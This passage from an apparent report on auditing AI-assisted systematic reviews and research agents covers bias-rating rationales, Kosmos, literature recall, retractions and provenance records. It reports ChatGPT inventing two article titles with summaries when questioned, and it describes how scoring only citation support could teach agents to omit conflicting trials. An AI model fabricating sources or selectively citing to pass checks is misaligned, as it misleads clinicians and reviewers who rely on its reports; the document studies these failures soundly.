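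The test covers only one disease, and an audit found that 0.8% of the clinicians' reference values contradicted the pages they cited.

### Ratings of bias and their reasons

A risk-of-bias rating is harder to trace to a passage in the trial's article than an extracted number is, because the article seldom states the rating. Reviewers using RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool, answer set questions, such as whether staff enrolling patients could have known which treatment came next. The answers lead to a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each type of bias, and then to an overall rating.

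*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, September 2026) examined whether the reasons language models give for bias ratings appear in the trial reports. The researchers had three OpenAI models, GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, answer the RoB 2 questions for 97 trials from a Cochrane review of mental health programmes in poorer countries and briefly explain each answer.

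To check an answer, software split the trial report into overlapping 1,400-character passages and ran a keyword search on them using the question, the model's answer and its explanation. GPT-5 then judged whether the five best matches supported the answer, contradicted it, did not contain the evidence, or fell outside the question, and quoted the text it relied on.

The table shows results for GPT-5's own ratings. "Broad agreement" merges neighbouring categories, such as "yes" and "probably yes". The last column is broad agreement minus the study's reported gap between agreement and support.

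| Heading | Exact agreement with reviewers | Broad agreement | Supported by the trial's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 64% | 98% | 81% |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 54% | 94% | 60% |
| Missing outcome data | 71% | 81% | 57% |
| Outcome measurement | 42% | 80% | 67% |
| Selective reporting | 45% | 95% | 62% |
| Overall rating | 91% | 100% | 63% |

The study's abstract gives broad agreement as 90% to 98% across the headings, but in the detailed results it is only about 80% for missing data and outcome measurement. Average support across all answers ranged only from 60% to 65% among the three models, even though GPT-3.5 is far older than GPT-5.

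A model can therefore give the same overall rating as Cochrane's reviewers for a reason that isn't in the trial report. For example, it might rate a trial as low risk of bias because an independent statistician prepared sealed envelopes, when the report mentions no envelopes. The rating may be right, since most trials of that kind conceal the next treatment assignment, but a reader who wants to dispute it has no passage in the report to check.

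The true share of unsupported reasons is probably lower than the study suggests. Support rose steadily as Liang and colleagues gave the judge one, three and then five passages, so a judge with the full report might have found support for more answers. Some answers are also correct because the report omits something. If it doesn't describe how the next treatment was concealed, the right answer is "no information". No passage can show that directly, so a checker has to search the entire document.

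The judge was also one of the models under test, so it could have rated its own reasoning too favourably. The Cochrane review came out in 2023, so the reviewers' ratings may have been in GPT-5's training data, which could have raised the agreement figures without improving the reasons.

More reasoning did help. When GPT-5 produced the ratings with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and broad agreement fell from 89.5% to 77.7%.

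### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

A model that has the right values and ratings still has to decide what they mean together. MedEvidence, built by Polzak and colleagues, tests this step with 284 questions taken from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that the data are insufficient. It receives the studies that Cochrane's reviewers used, so it does not have to search for them.

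The best of 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%). GPT-4.1 reached 60.4%. Three outside clinicians, who had the same material and about ten minutes per question, averaged 72% on 20 questions each. The comparison is rough because the clinicians answered so few questions, but it suggests that the models disagreed with the reviewers partly because the task is difficult.

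DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers' answer in 92% of cases when every study supported that answer on its own, but in only 41% when none did. The CPR question belongs in the second group. Models often seem to count how many studies support each answer, whereas a meta-analysis can find an effect that each study was too small to detect. The comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also classified what each study showed on its own, and a model that misreads a single study will also tend to misread the set.

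The models also tended not to answer that an effect was uncertain. One question was whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with HIV and a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and the other found a significantly higher risk. A model answered that the risk is higher, but Cochrane's reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the staff who diagnosed the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received. The last reason is a risk-of-bias judgment, and it helped change the conclusion. Telling the models to grade each study's design before answering did not remove this tendency.

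AI may be able to do better than these scores suggest. The models received only the abstract for 215 of the 329 articles, and a question could stay in the test even if studies with up to a quarter of the weight in the original meta-analysis lacked usable numbers. The models also answered in text, and the paper describes no software for running the calculation. A current agent could extract the CPR results, pool them in code and get 1.21. The newest of the 25 models date from 2025, so the test does not show how well late-2026 models would do.

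### Kosmos and the claim of full auditability

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, can run such calculations, and its reports link to them. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours. According to its technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), it proceeds in cycles of up to ten tasks, each handled by an agent that either analyses data or searches the literature. Summaries of the results go into a shared store, the "world model", which the system uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

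At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code and its output. The company's announcement, also titled *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), makes the stronger claim that readers can trace each conclusion to specific passages or lines of code, and that the reports are therefore "fully auditable at all times".

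Checking every claim in an average report would take 25 to 33 hours, assuming 20 minutes per claim and 75 to 100 claims (three or four findings with about 25 claims each). Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a person would need about four months to do the work of a full run. By these figures the reports are auditable, although 20 minutes may be too little for a claim that rests on a notebook, since an average analysis has around 250 lines of code.

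But the links cover only the claims that reached the report. Each finding draws on eight or nine agent runs, so a report cites at most about 36 of the roughly 200 runs in an average session. The rest may include failed analyses and tests that found nothing, which a reader needs to know about to interpret a significant result. If an agent runs 100 tests on data with no real effects, about five will be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs make this more likely.

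### The test of 102 statements

To measure accuracy, the company asked scientists to label 102 statements from three reports it considered representative, marking each as supported or refuted. The technical report gives only percentages for each type of statement, so the counts below are inferred from those percentages, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Type of statement | Statements | Judged accurate | 95% confidence interval |
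|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The intervals are wide, especially for synthesis, where two more correct statements would have raised the score by over ten points. They should be wider still, because they treat the statements as independent. Statements from the same report share a dataset and often an analysis, so one mistake can affect several of them. Synthesis statements are probably less accurate than data-analysis statements, since a gap this large would seldom arise by chance, but how much less accurate is very uncertain.

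The scientists did not see the evidence behind the statements and were told not to open the citations or use them as evidence. They wrote their own code to check data analysis statements and did their own search to check literature statements. This is a good way to check whether a statement is true, because the system's reasoning cannot sway the evaluator, but it doesn't test whether the cited source supports the statement. If Kosmos stated a true fact and cited an irrelevant paper, the statement passed. The 82.1% for literature is therefore not comparable with the support rates in SourceCheckup or *OpenBioRQ*, which did measure whether sources supported the claims.

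One refuted statement came from a study of mice whose brains are protected when their bodies cool. Kosmos had reported a very strong negative correlation between two substances in the brains of mice kept warm. When an evaluator repeated the analysis, the correlation was weak and not significant. Kosmos seemed to have mixed up the values of some of the mice. The statement linked to a notebook, but finding the mix-up required comparing the notebook's numbers with the dataset. People make such mistakes too, as the evaluators' instructions list six warm mice, while the dataset's description lists five.

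For synthesis statements, evaluators had to assume that the underlying findings were correct and judge only whether the conclusion followed from them. In the same mouse study, one type of fat made up 31.0% of a class of brain fats in cooled mice, 30.0% in warm mice and 30.6% in untreated mice. Kosmos concluded that this pointed to a way of adapting to cold. The evaluator rejected the conclusion because the difference was so small and the untreated mice fell in the middle. Because the 57.9% rests on the assumption that the findings are correct, the share of conclusions that both follow from their findings and rest on correct ones could be lower.

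The scoring was lenient in other ways. A literature statement could pass if some parts had support and others were ambiguous. When an evaluator was unsure because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the company clarified it or added information and asked again.

Kosmos's accuracy was 57.9% on statements that combine several findings, which are the closest to conclusions in the usual sense. The announcement's figure of 79.4% for accurate "conclusions" covers all 102 statements, most of which report a single analysis or a fact from the literature. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the lower score to the system's tendency to treat statistical significance as scientific value, and they consider human evaluation of the reports essential.

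### An independent audit in radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) reports an audit of Kosmos by researchers outside the company that makes it. They had Kosmos propose hypotheses from three public datasets on radiation and reconstructed the analysis behind each hypothesis. They then tested how often randomly chosen genes would perform as well as those Kosmos had selected. This test guards against a common problem in genetics, where the activity of so many genes rises and falls together that an arbitrary set can appear to predict an outcome.

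Kosmos's first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that helps to prevent cancer. The correlation was weak and ran in the opposite direction (−0.40), and 76% of random five-gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat class the hypothesis as false, which is a little too firm because the data covered only four cell lines. With four data points, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so no result could have reached significance. The data do not support the hypothesis, and Kosmos should not have presented it as a discovery, but a larger study could still find a link.

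The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, CDO1 and OGT, before radiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched, and the auditors count this as the supported finding. OGT failed the same test because 34% of random genes matched its correlation.

The CDO1 result needs confirmation in new data. The audit used the same dataset in which Kosmos had found the gene, and 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is still 39 genes. If Kosmos picked CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, we would expect CDO1 to beat most random genes in that dataset even if the link were a coincidence. The auditors acknowledge reusing the data and that an independent dataset would have been better.

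The third result was uncertain. Kosmos had proposed a set of 12 genes to predict whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, a score based on these genes ranked pairs of patients correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and fewer than 2% of random 12-gene sets did as well or better. But 37% of random sets had at least as large an effect on the estimated risk. The 12 genes may simply reflect how fast the tumour cells divide, which many other sets of genes would also capture.

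Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but the audit does show that links to code are not enough to check a conclusion. Although all the calculations could be traced, someone still had to design a comparison that Kosmos had not made.

### Several papers, one group of patients

A conclusion also looks stronger than it is if the report counts the same patients more than once. In the drug X example, suppose trial A's researchers published their results in two articles and an agent entered both. The pooled reduction would rise from 3.7 to 4.2 mmHg, and the confidence interval would narrow from 1.6–5.8 to 2.5–5.9.

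Such overlap is harder to spot in cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time without assigning treatments. Different teams may analyse different years or age groups from the same cohort and have no authors in common. Three papers might each find that people who take drug X have fewer falls, and a report might call this "consistent evidence from three studies" even though all three used the same health records. If those records miss falls that people don't report to a doctor, all three papers have the same flaw.

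A short formula shows how much a second paper adds. If two papers have the same standard error s, and their results have a correlation r because they share participants, then the standard error of their average is

s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If the two papers share no participants, r is 0 and the standard error falls to 0.71s. If their samples are equally large and have half their participants in common, r is about 0.5 and the standard error is 0.87s. If the participants and the analysis are identical, the standard error stays at s and the second paper adds no information.

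Overlap can also occur inside one analysis. Kosmos reportedly discovered that high blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. It used Mendelian randomization, which treats genetic differences between people as a natural experiment and compares a gene variant's effect on the protein with its effect on the heart. Kosmos received the data on these effects as two datasets, but according to their description, both came from the same European cohort. Chance patterns in a shared cohort can bias the result towards the ordinary correlation between protein and disease, which the method is meant to avoid. This bias is usually small if the gene variants strongly influence the protein, but a reader who sees two cited datasets may still assume that they are independent.

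AI agents add a new form of double counting because they can easily repeat an analysis. To check a Kosmos finding on proteins in Alzheimer's disease, Mitchener and colleagues had an agent test the claim five times on the original dataset, and all five runs supported it. This agreement shows that the calculation is repeatable, but every run used the same data from ten patients. Five more runs on a separate public dataset gave results in the same direction, so the ten runs provide two pieces of evidence, one from each dataset.

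A developer can make overlap between study participants visible by storing, with each extracted value, a label for the group of people it came from. The label can be the registration number for a trial, or the cohort's name with the places and dates of recruitment for a cohort study. Software can then warn the user when two values in a calculation have the same label, and the report can give the number of separate groups of people that support a conclusion as well as the number of papers.

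## Studies that are missed and studies that should have been excluded

Checking every link in a report can show whether the cited sources exist and support their claims, but not whether the report missed a study. Suppose a research agent finds trials A and B of drug X but misses trial C, a small trial that found no effect. Pooling A and B gives a reduction of 4.3 mmHg (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.6), compared with 3.7 mmHg (1.6 to 5.8) for all three. Both links work, both numbers match their tables, and the arithmetic is correct. A reader could discover trial C only by running a new search or comparing the report with another review.

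Link checks can also pass a study that the report should have excluded. A retracted trial usually stays online with a retraction notice, so its link still works and its table still contains the quoted number.

### Recall in the dental implantology comparison

Researchers measure missed studies by recall, also called sensitivity:

recall = eligible studies found ÷ all eligible studies

Precision is the share of retrieved studies that are eligible. Nobody knows how many eligible studies exist in total, so a test needs a reference set, usually the studies included in a human review.

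*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's deep research tool against two human reviewers on the topic of AI in dental implantology. Both sides used the same PubMed search terms and similar inclusion rules. The reviewers found 124 records and judged 23 articles eligible. ChatGPT reported 114 records and 13 included articles but listed only 11. When the researchers asked about the other two, it invented two titles, with summaries and reasons for excluding them. Counting only the 11 listed articles, its recall was 11/23, or 47.8%. ChatGPT took 19 minutes, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

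With only 23 articles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 67%. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since its lists of missed articles add up to 17, not 12. It describes one of ChatGPT's 11 articles as ineligible because only the introduction mentions AI, and removing that article from both counts gives 10/22, or 45%.

ChatGPT's specificity, the share of ineligible records it correctly left out, was 98%. Any short list would have high specificity here, because 101 of the 124 records were ineligible and it would leave out most of them. The calculation also seems to wrongly count the two invented articles among those 101 records, since 99/101 is 98%.

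### Where studies get lost

A database search finds only the records that match its terms. If a trial report refers to drug X by its development code, a search for the brand name may miss it. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested searches written by a language model for 81 published reviews. On average, the searches found 62% of the studies included in each review, but 35 searches found all of them and 18 found none. A better prompt for identifying the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes raised the average to 87%, and only three searches found none. The test excluded searches that returned more than 1,000 records, so it provides little evidence about broad topics.

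Searches written by people also miss relevant studies. Klerings's overview of research up to August 2025, *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, reports that these searches had a median recall of 88% and a precision of 2%, or one relevant study in every 50 records. Two experimental models trained for the task had a recall above 90%, but the one with the higher recall returned more than 3,000 records for each relevant study.

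The search also has to cover the right databases, and reviewers have to obtain the full articles. In *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) searched two databases but no preprints, dissertations or gray literature (reports published outside journals). They could not obtain 25 of the 229 full texts they sought, and they excluded one paper that met every other criterion because it was in Spanish. Readers can judge these losses because the article reports them. An agent that cannot open a paywalled article may leave it out, and readers could not tell without search logs or an exclusion list.

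Agents also have to decide when to stop searching, and *DeepSearchQA* (2026) points out that they get no explicit signal that a search is complete. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test outside medicine, the best of seven deep research agents found only 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited. In a re-test, three other agents found at most 25.1%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered their precision. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, found that the same prompt produced markedly different reports each time, and that combining several runs roughly doubled the literature covered.

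Reviewers can miss a study that their search found if nobody reads its abstract. When there are thousands of abstracts, reviewers can have software rank them and read only those near the top. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether this is safe by repeating the searches of 25 Cochrane reviews and asking GPT-5 to rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely they were to be included. The abstracts included 535 main reports of studies that Cochrane's reviewers had accepted. GPT-5 placed 425 of these (79.4%) in the top 15%, so reviewers who stopped there would have missed 110. They would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find the lowest-ranked report.

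Sung and colleagues could not explain why some eligible studies ranked so low, but they suggest that a better prompt might have helped. Reviewers might also recover some of the 110 through other publications from the same trials, such as a protocol. A second program, ASReviewLab, learns from the reviewer's decisions during screening. In ten of the reviews, it presented 89% of the 419 included publications within the first 500 abstracts. The researchers stopped there, with 46 still to be found.

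Losses at successive steps multiply:

overall recall = share found by the search × share obtained in full text × share kept in screening

If 100 eligible trials exist, a search with 88% recall finds 88 of them. If reviewers can obtain 89% of the full texts, as Altammami and colleagues did, 78 remain. If screening keeps 96.7% of those, about 76 reach the report. AI search tools have often done much worse at the search step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) gives a median recall of 17% across 18 studies published by October 2025, and a range of 0% to 97%. At the median, no more than 17 of the 100 trials could reach the report, even with perfect screening.

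### otto-SR and the studies that people miss

During screening, AI may already miss fewer studies than people do. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues developed otto-SR, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. In their preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, they tested it on 32,357 records from five reviews. It kept 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included, while graduate-level researchers who repeated the screening kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible records.

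The developers then applied otto-SR to all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal, which together had 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original reviews had found 64. Two people reviewed each discrepancy. In the new analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in a third, so the differences could affect the conclusions of a quarter of the reviews.

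Some of the additional studies may be too recent for the original authors to have found, because otto-SR updated the reviews as well as reproducing them. However, according to the preprint's first abstract, which Gary Price (2025) reposted, the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review. This is good evidence that even Cochrane reviews are incomplete.

The developers' claims have changed over time. In the first abstract, they described a system covering everything "from initial search to analysis" and claimed "superhuman performance". In a later version of the preprint, they list only screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, and call performance "high". When Cao presented the work at a conference in May 2026, the abstract covered screening and extraction but again used the word "superhuman".

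Klerings criticises otto-SR's marketing for promising a complete evidence synthesis when the preprint tested only screening and extraction. The preprint therefore does not show that otto-SR can search well. The developers also equate its two days of work on the Cochrane reviews with 12 "work-years". *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) notes that this assumes one year per review. A review that takes a year does not usually occupy someone full-time, so the figure probably exaggerates the labour saved.

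Independent tests would help, but the developers had not released otto-SR publicly as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki. In a paper-based assessment, Cochrane shortlisted otto-SR and eight other tools from 48 submissions, and ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest, according to slides published by the US National Academies. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes CESAR, a trial Cochrane has designed to compare several AI tools with a shared control group. The trial can add or drop tools as results come in.

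### Why the results differ so much

Tests in which AI has to find the studies itself show lower recall than otto-SR's. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), three chatbots gave 720 answers to medical questions that Cochrane reviews had addressed. On average, ChatGPT 5.5 found 63.1% of the studies in the relevant review, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17.3%. The chatbots also cited an average of 5.0% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had excluded. The recall figures may be too high if a chatbot found the Cochrane review and took references from it.

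*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* compared Elicit, a search tool for research papers, with the original searches of four reviews. Elicit found an average of 37.9% of the studies included in the reviews, compared with 93.5% for the original searches. But its precision was about 40%, compared with 8%, and it found some eligible studies that the original searches had missed. Elicit could therefore be a useful addition to an ordinary search.

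| Test | What the AI had to do | Reference set | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* | Search for papers | Studies in four reviews | 37.9% |
| Bencze and colleagues | Search PubMed and select articles | 23 articles chosen by two reviewers | 47.8% |
| *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (ChatGPT 5.5) | Answer questions with references | Studies in Cochrane reviews | 63.1% |
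| Sung and colleagues (GPT-5) | Rank abstracts already found | Main reports of studies in Cochrane reviews | 79.4% in the top 15% |
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (otto-SR) | Accept or reject records already found | Studies in five reviews | 96.7% |

Much of the gap arises because otto-SR had to recognise eligible studies in a set of records that already included them, whereas ChatGPT had to find them among all the articles in PubMed.

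An AI system's score also depends on the reference set. The original Cochrane reviewers found only 64 of the 114 studies that otto-SR found, or 56%, assuming all 114 were available to them. Yet an AI system that found the same 64 would score 100% in a test that used the original reviews as the reference set. If it also found the other 50, the test would count them as errors unless somebody checked them.

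The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* notes that scoring review authors against their own final decisions probably makes them look too good. The otto-SR study avoided this by having other researchers repeat the screening, but these researchers may have known less about the topic than the original authors, so their 81.7% is not an estimate of the share of studies a Cochrane team would keep.

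Performance also depends on the topic. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a review of AI in health economics, lists screening studies, mostly of older models, in which sensitivity ranged from 42% to 96%. It finds that results vary more between reviews than between models. Reviewers starting on a new topic should test a tool on a sample of their own records before relying on its average score.

### Prominent and freely available papers

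The studies that AI tools miss differ systematically from the ones they find. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) compared four AI tools with PubMed on four topics in cardiology. The articles ChatGPT-5 returned had a median of 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed. ChatGPT-5's articles also tended to come from journals with a higher impact factor. None of the five tools found 26 of the 59 studies that human reviews of the same topics had cited, perhaps partly because the tools were asked for only about ten articles per query.

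The articles from ChatGPT-5 also tended to describe larger studies, with a median of 381 patients compared with 110 for PubMed, although the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.097). Preferring well-known papers is sensible if a reader wants an introduction to a topic, but it can bias an evidence synthesis because trials with striking results tend to attract more citations than trials that find no effect. An agent might therefore overlook a study like Trial C of drug X.

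The agents' dependence on open-access papers can add a separate bias if paywalled studies differ from the rest. Bencze and colleagues told ChatGPT to include paywalled articles, but their results don't show whether it included them as readily as free ones.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, the tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the retracted article, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why.

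ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, did not get all five right for any article. In the overviews and lists, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in two of 15 cases and SciSpace did so in eight. Hammer suggests that some research tools rely on databases that are not updated regularly with new retractions.

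The test probably overstates how often retracted papers appear in ordinary answers. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers on the Retraction Watch website, and the questions used keywords from the articles themselves. The scoring was also strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. However, the last question revealed that the article had been retracted. The products have changed since 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current versions.

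A single retraction can change a conclusion. If a journal retracted trial A of drug X, the pooled reduction from trials B and C would be 2.0 mmHg, with an interval from a reduction of 5.2 to an increase of 1.2. The report could no longer claim a clear effect. Software can catch retracted studies without relying on a model's memory by looking up each reference in a retraction database. But if the report cites a meta-analysis that includes trial A, the software would also have to check the studies in that meta-analysis.

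### Conflicting results left out of the text

An agent can find a study, judge it eligible and still leave it out of the text. Suppose the agent has read all three trials of drug X and writes "Trials show that drug X lowers blood pressure", with links to trials A and B but not to the third, which does not support that conclusion. Both linked sources support the sentence, so it passes a support check. Citing only the studies that agree with a conclusion is called selective citation.

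Some ways of scoring reports could encourage agents to omit contrary evidence. If the agent also cited trial C for the sentence, a judge might mark the citation as unsupported because that trial found no effect. A developer who trained an agent only to raise the share of supported citations could therefore teach it to leave out such trials. Developers could counter this by also scoring whether a report discloses contradictions between its sources.

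Few studies have directly measured how often agents leave out conflicting results. Wong and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's agent took minutes to write long, referenced texts on disputed clinical questions, such as which drugs to use to prevent blood clots after a tear in a neck artery. This is useful, but it does not show that the agent represented both sides fairly. MedEvidence provides indirect evidence, since models given conflicting studies tended not to call an effect uncertain, as in the question about early HIV treatment.

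Trial A found a reduction of 5 mmHg and trial C found a difference of 0 mmHg, but the two results are compatible. Trial C's 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 5.5 mmHg to an increase of 5.5 mmHg, which includes trial A's estimate. The difference between the trials has a standard error of √(1.41² + 2.83²), or about 3.2 mmHg, so a gap of 5 mmHg or more would arise by chance about 11% of the time if the true effects were equal. A good report would include trial C in the pooled estimate and explain that it was too small to settle the question, rather than just say that "results are mixed".

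## The records an audit needs and the rules for reporting them

An outsider cannot tell from the links in a finished report why trial C is missing, or whether the model read all of trial A's article or only its abstract. Finding out requires a provenance record, which is a stored account of the searches, sources, steps and model versions used to produce the report. Under current rules, authors should provide parts of this record, but few of the rules are binding.

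### What to store

| What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Protocol, with dated changes | Did the team set its rules before it saw the results? |
| Search terms, databases, dates and raw results | Could the search have found trial C? |
| Every record screened, with the decision and reason | Did the search find trial C, and why did the report exclude it? |
| Copies of the sources as the model received them | Did the model have the right article, and all of it? |
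| Prompts, including earlier versions | What did the team tell the model to do? |
| Model names, versions, settings and dates | Which system made each decision? |
| Extraction table with page and passage | Where does each number come from? |
| Code, data and software versions | Does the calculation give the reported result? |
| Human corrections, with the original values | What did people check, and how often was the model wrong? |

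An audit needs copies of the sources, which are easy to overlook. In *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, Barbilian, Moga and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on bone implants shaped to fit individual patients, and left all the screening and data extraction to software, mostly AI models. The software at first attached the wrong articles to most records. After the team fixed this, 14 of the stored files turned out to be web pages that showed an article's title but none of its text. These pages had passed a check that compared titles, and the team found them only by going through the files.

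Copyright often prevents a team from publishing these copies. The team can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. An outsider with the same file will get the same code, but the codes won't match if the publisher stamps each download with the user's details.

### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a format for provenance records called PROV. It dates from April 2013 and is not specific to medicine or AI. W3C's *PROV-DM* describes three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a number or a sentence. An activity is a step that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that is responsible for a step or its product.

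A record for trial A of drug X might contain these entries:

| Entry | PROV relation |
|---|---|
| The extraction step read the PDF of trial A's article | used |
| The value "−5 mmHg" came out of the extraction step | wasGeneratedBy |
| A named version of a language model carried out the step | wasAssociatedWith |
| The model worked on behalf of a named reviewer | actedOnBehalfOf |
| The sentence "Drug X lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg" is based on that value | wasDerivedFrom |

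An outsider can follow these entries from the sentence back to the PDF. If a journal retracts trial A, a program can also use them to list every number and sentence that depends on it.

An ordinary log of an agent's actions is less useful because it only lists steps in order. If the agent opened 40 articles before it wrote a sentence, any of them could be the source. A PROV record can identify the one article used, but "derived from" means only that one thing went into making another. If the model had ignored the placebo group and recorded a reduction of 13 mmHg, the record would contain the same five entries with a different number, and every entry would still be true.

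PROV's basic vocabulary can be extended, according to the metadata organization Dublin Core, so developers can add the missing information. For each claim, developers could store the exact passage, a judgement of whether it supports the claim, and the name of the person or model that made the judgement. The judgement may be wrong, but an outsider can see and dispute it. Some automated audits use graphs of this kind.

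### Why rerunning a report is a weak check

An outsider could also run the same agent on the same question and compare the two reports, but a difference between them would not show which one is wrong.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text. In the claim-locking experiment on brain imaging, repeated reports on identical evidence shared only 15% to 32% of their numbers when the software just instructed the model or checked its text. Agents that also search can vary in what they read, which is why, in the guide for life scientists, combining several runs roughly doubled the literature covered.

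Cochrane's planned CESAR trial of AI tools will measure this variation in reviewing tasks. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner says the researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in a single day and compare recall. A model update is unlikely to affect the result in such a short period. However, recall can stay the same even when the runs find different trials. Two runs could each find 90 of 100 eligible trials but have only 80 in common. The researchers would therefore need to compare the lists of studies as well as the totals.

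Companies also withdraw old models, so an outsider may have to use a different one, which can change the results. In the implant review, AI assessors from two companies used the same written instructions to rate 179 case series (studies of patients without a comparison group) on a ten-item checklist. Their scores were identical for 32.4% of the studies and within one point for 60.3%. A newer model from the same company might differ less from the original.

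The sources change too. When Barbilian and colleagues ran their main search on 2 September 2026, the research database OpenAlex rejected every request because they had reached a daily limit. They tried again the next day, and 68 of the 639 studies they included came only from OpenAlex. Elicit, whose search tool can produce systematic reviews, acknowledges that searching by meaning is less reproducible than searching by keyword. It calls its keyword searches "100% reproducible", but that can be true only while the databases stay the same.

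If a model gives the same answer when rerun, that is only modest evidence that the answer is correct, because the model can repeat a mistake. Rerunning stored code is more useful, because an outsider can also change one input and see how much the result depends on it.

### What the implant review lets a reader check

The implant review is a good test of these ideas because its authors documented far more than most. They wrote a protocol before the search and listed every later change with its date. A simple program then discarded more than half of the 5,059 records from the search. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI screened the rest, extracted the data, rated the studies and drafted the article, mostly within two days. The article names the models and gives the number of records at each step, and its appendix logs which system did what.

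Readers can examine one important correction in the published material. The submitted version pooled seven studies of how closely the surgical result matched the plan, and found a standardised difference (measured in standard deviations) of −0.72 in favour of patient-specific implants. After peer review, two AI systems reread the studies' methods. One study had not measured deviation from the plan. Another had been counted as favouring conventional implants, although its authors had reported the opposite. Keeping only the four studies with comparable measures changed the result to −1.21. The appendix quotes the sentence behind each decision, so anyone with access to the articles can check them.

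A reader can also find remaining mistakes. The discussion states that every pooled estimate comes from surgery on the skull, face and jaws, but the article's tables show that at least five of the 11 studies in the estimate for operating time concern the pelvis, spine, elbow or collarbone. The abstract reports that two studies used an AI model for a real patient, while the results section reports only one. The authors used a program to check that every number in the text also appears in their data, but they acknowledge that it cannot check whether a number is in the right sentence.

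Other decisions are harder to check. According to the methods section, the reasons for each exclusion are published, but the data statement lists the screening results, instructions, raw searches, code and corrections as available only on request. A reader who wants to know why a particular study is missing may therefore have to write to the authors. They also did not register the protocol publicly, so a reader needs access to their repository to confirm its date.

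These records matter because the simple program that ran first excluded 2,682 records, for example when the text contained no term for a patient-specific device. The team rechecked 25 of these exclusions and found no errors. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as 13.7%, which would mean about 350 wrongly excluded records. An outsider with the full list could check more of the exclusions.

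### Why agreement between models is not verification

Two AI screeners from different companies read the records that remained. In the main search, they agreed on whether to include a record 94.7% of the time. Researchers often convert such figures to Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.87 implies a chance agreement of about 60%. That kappa is high by the usual standards, but it measures only whether two readers agree, not whether they are right.

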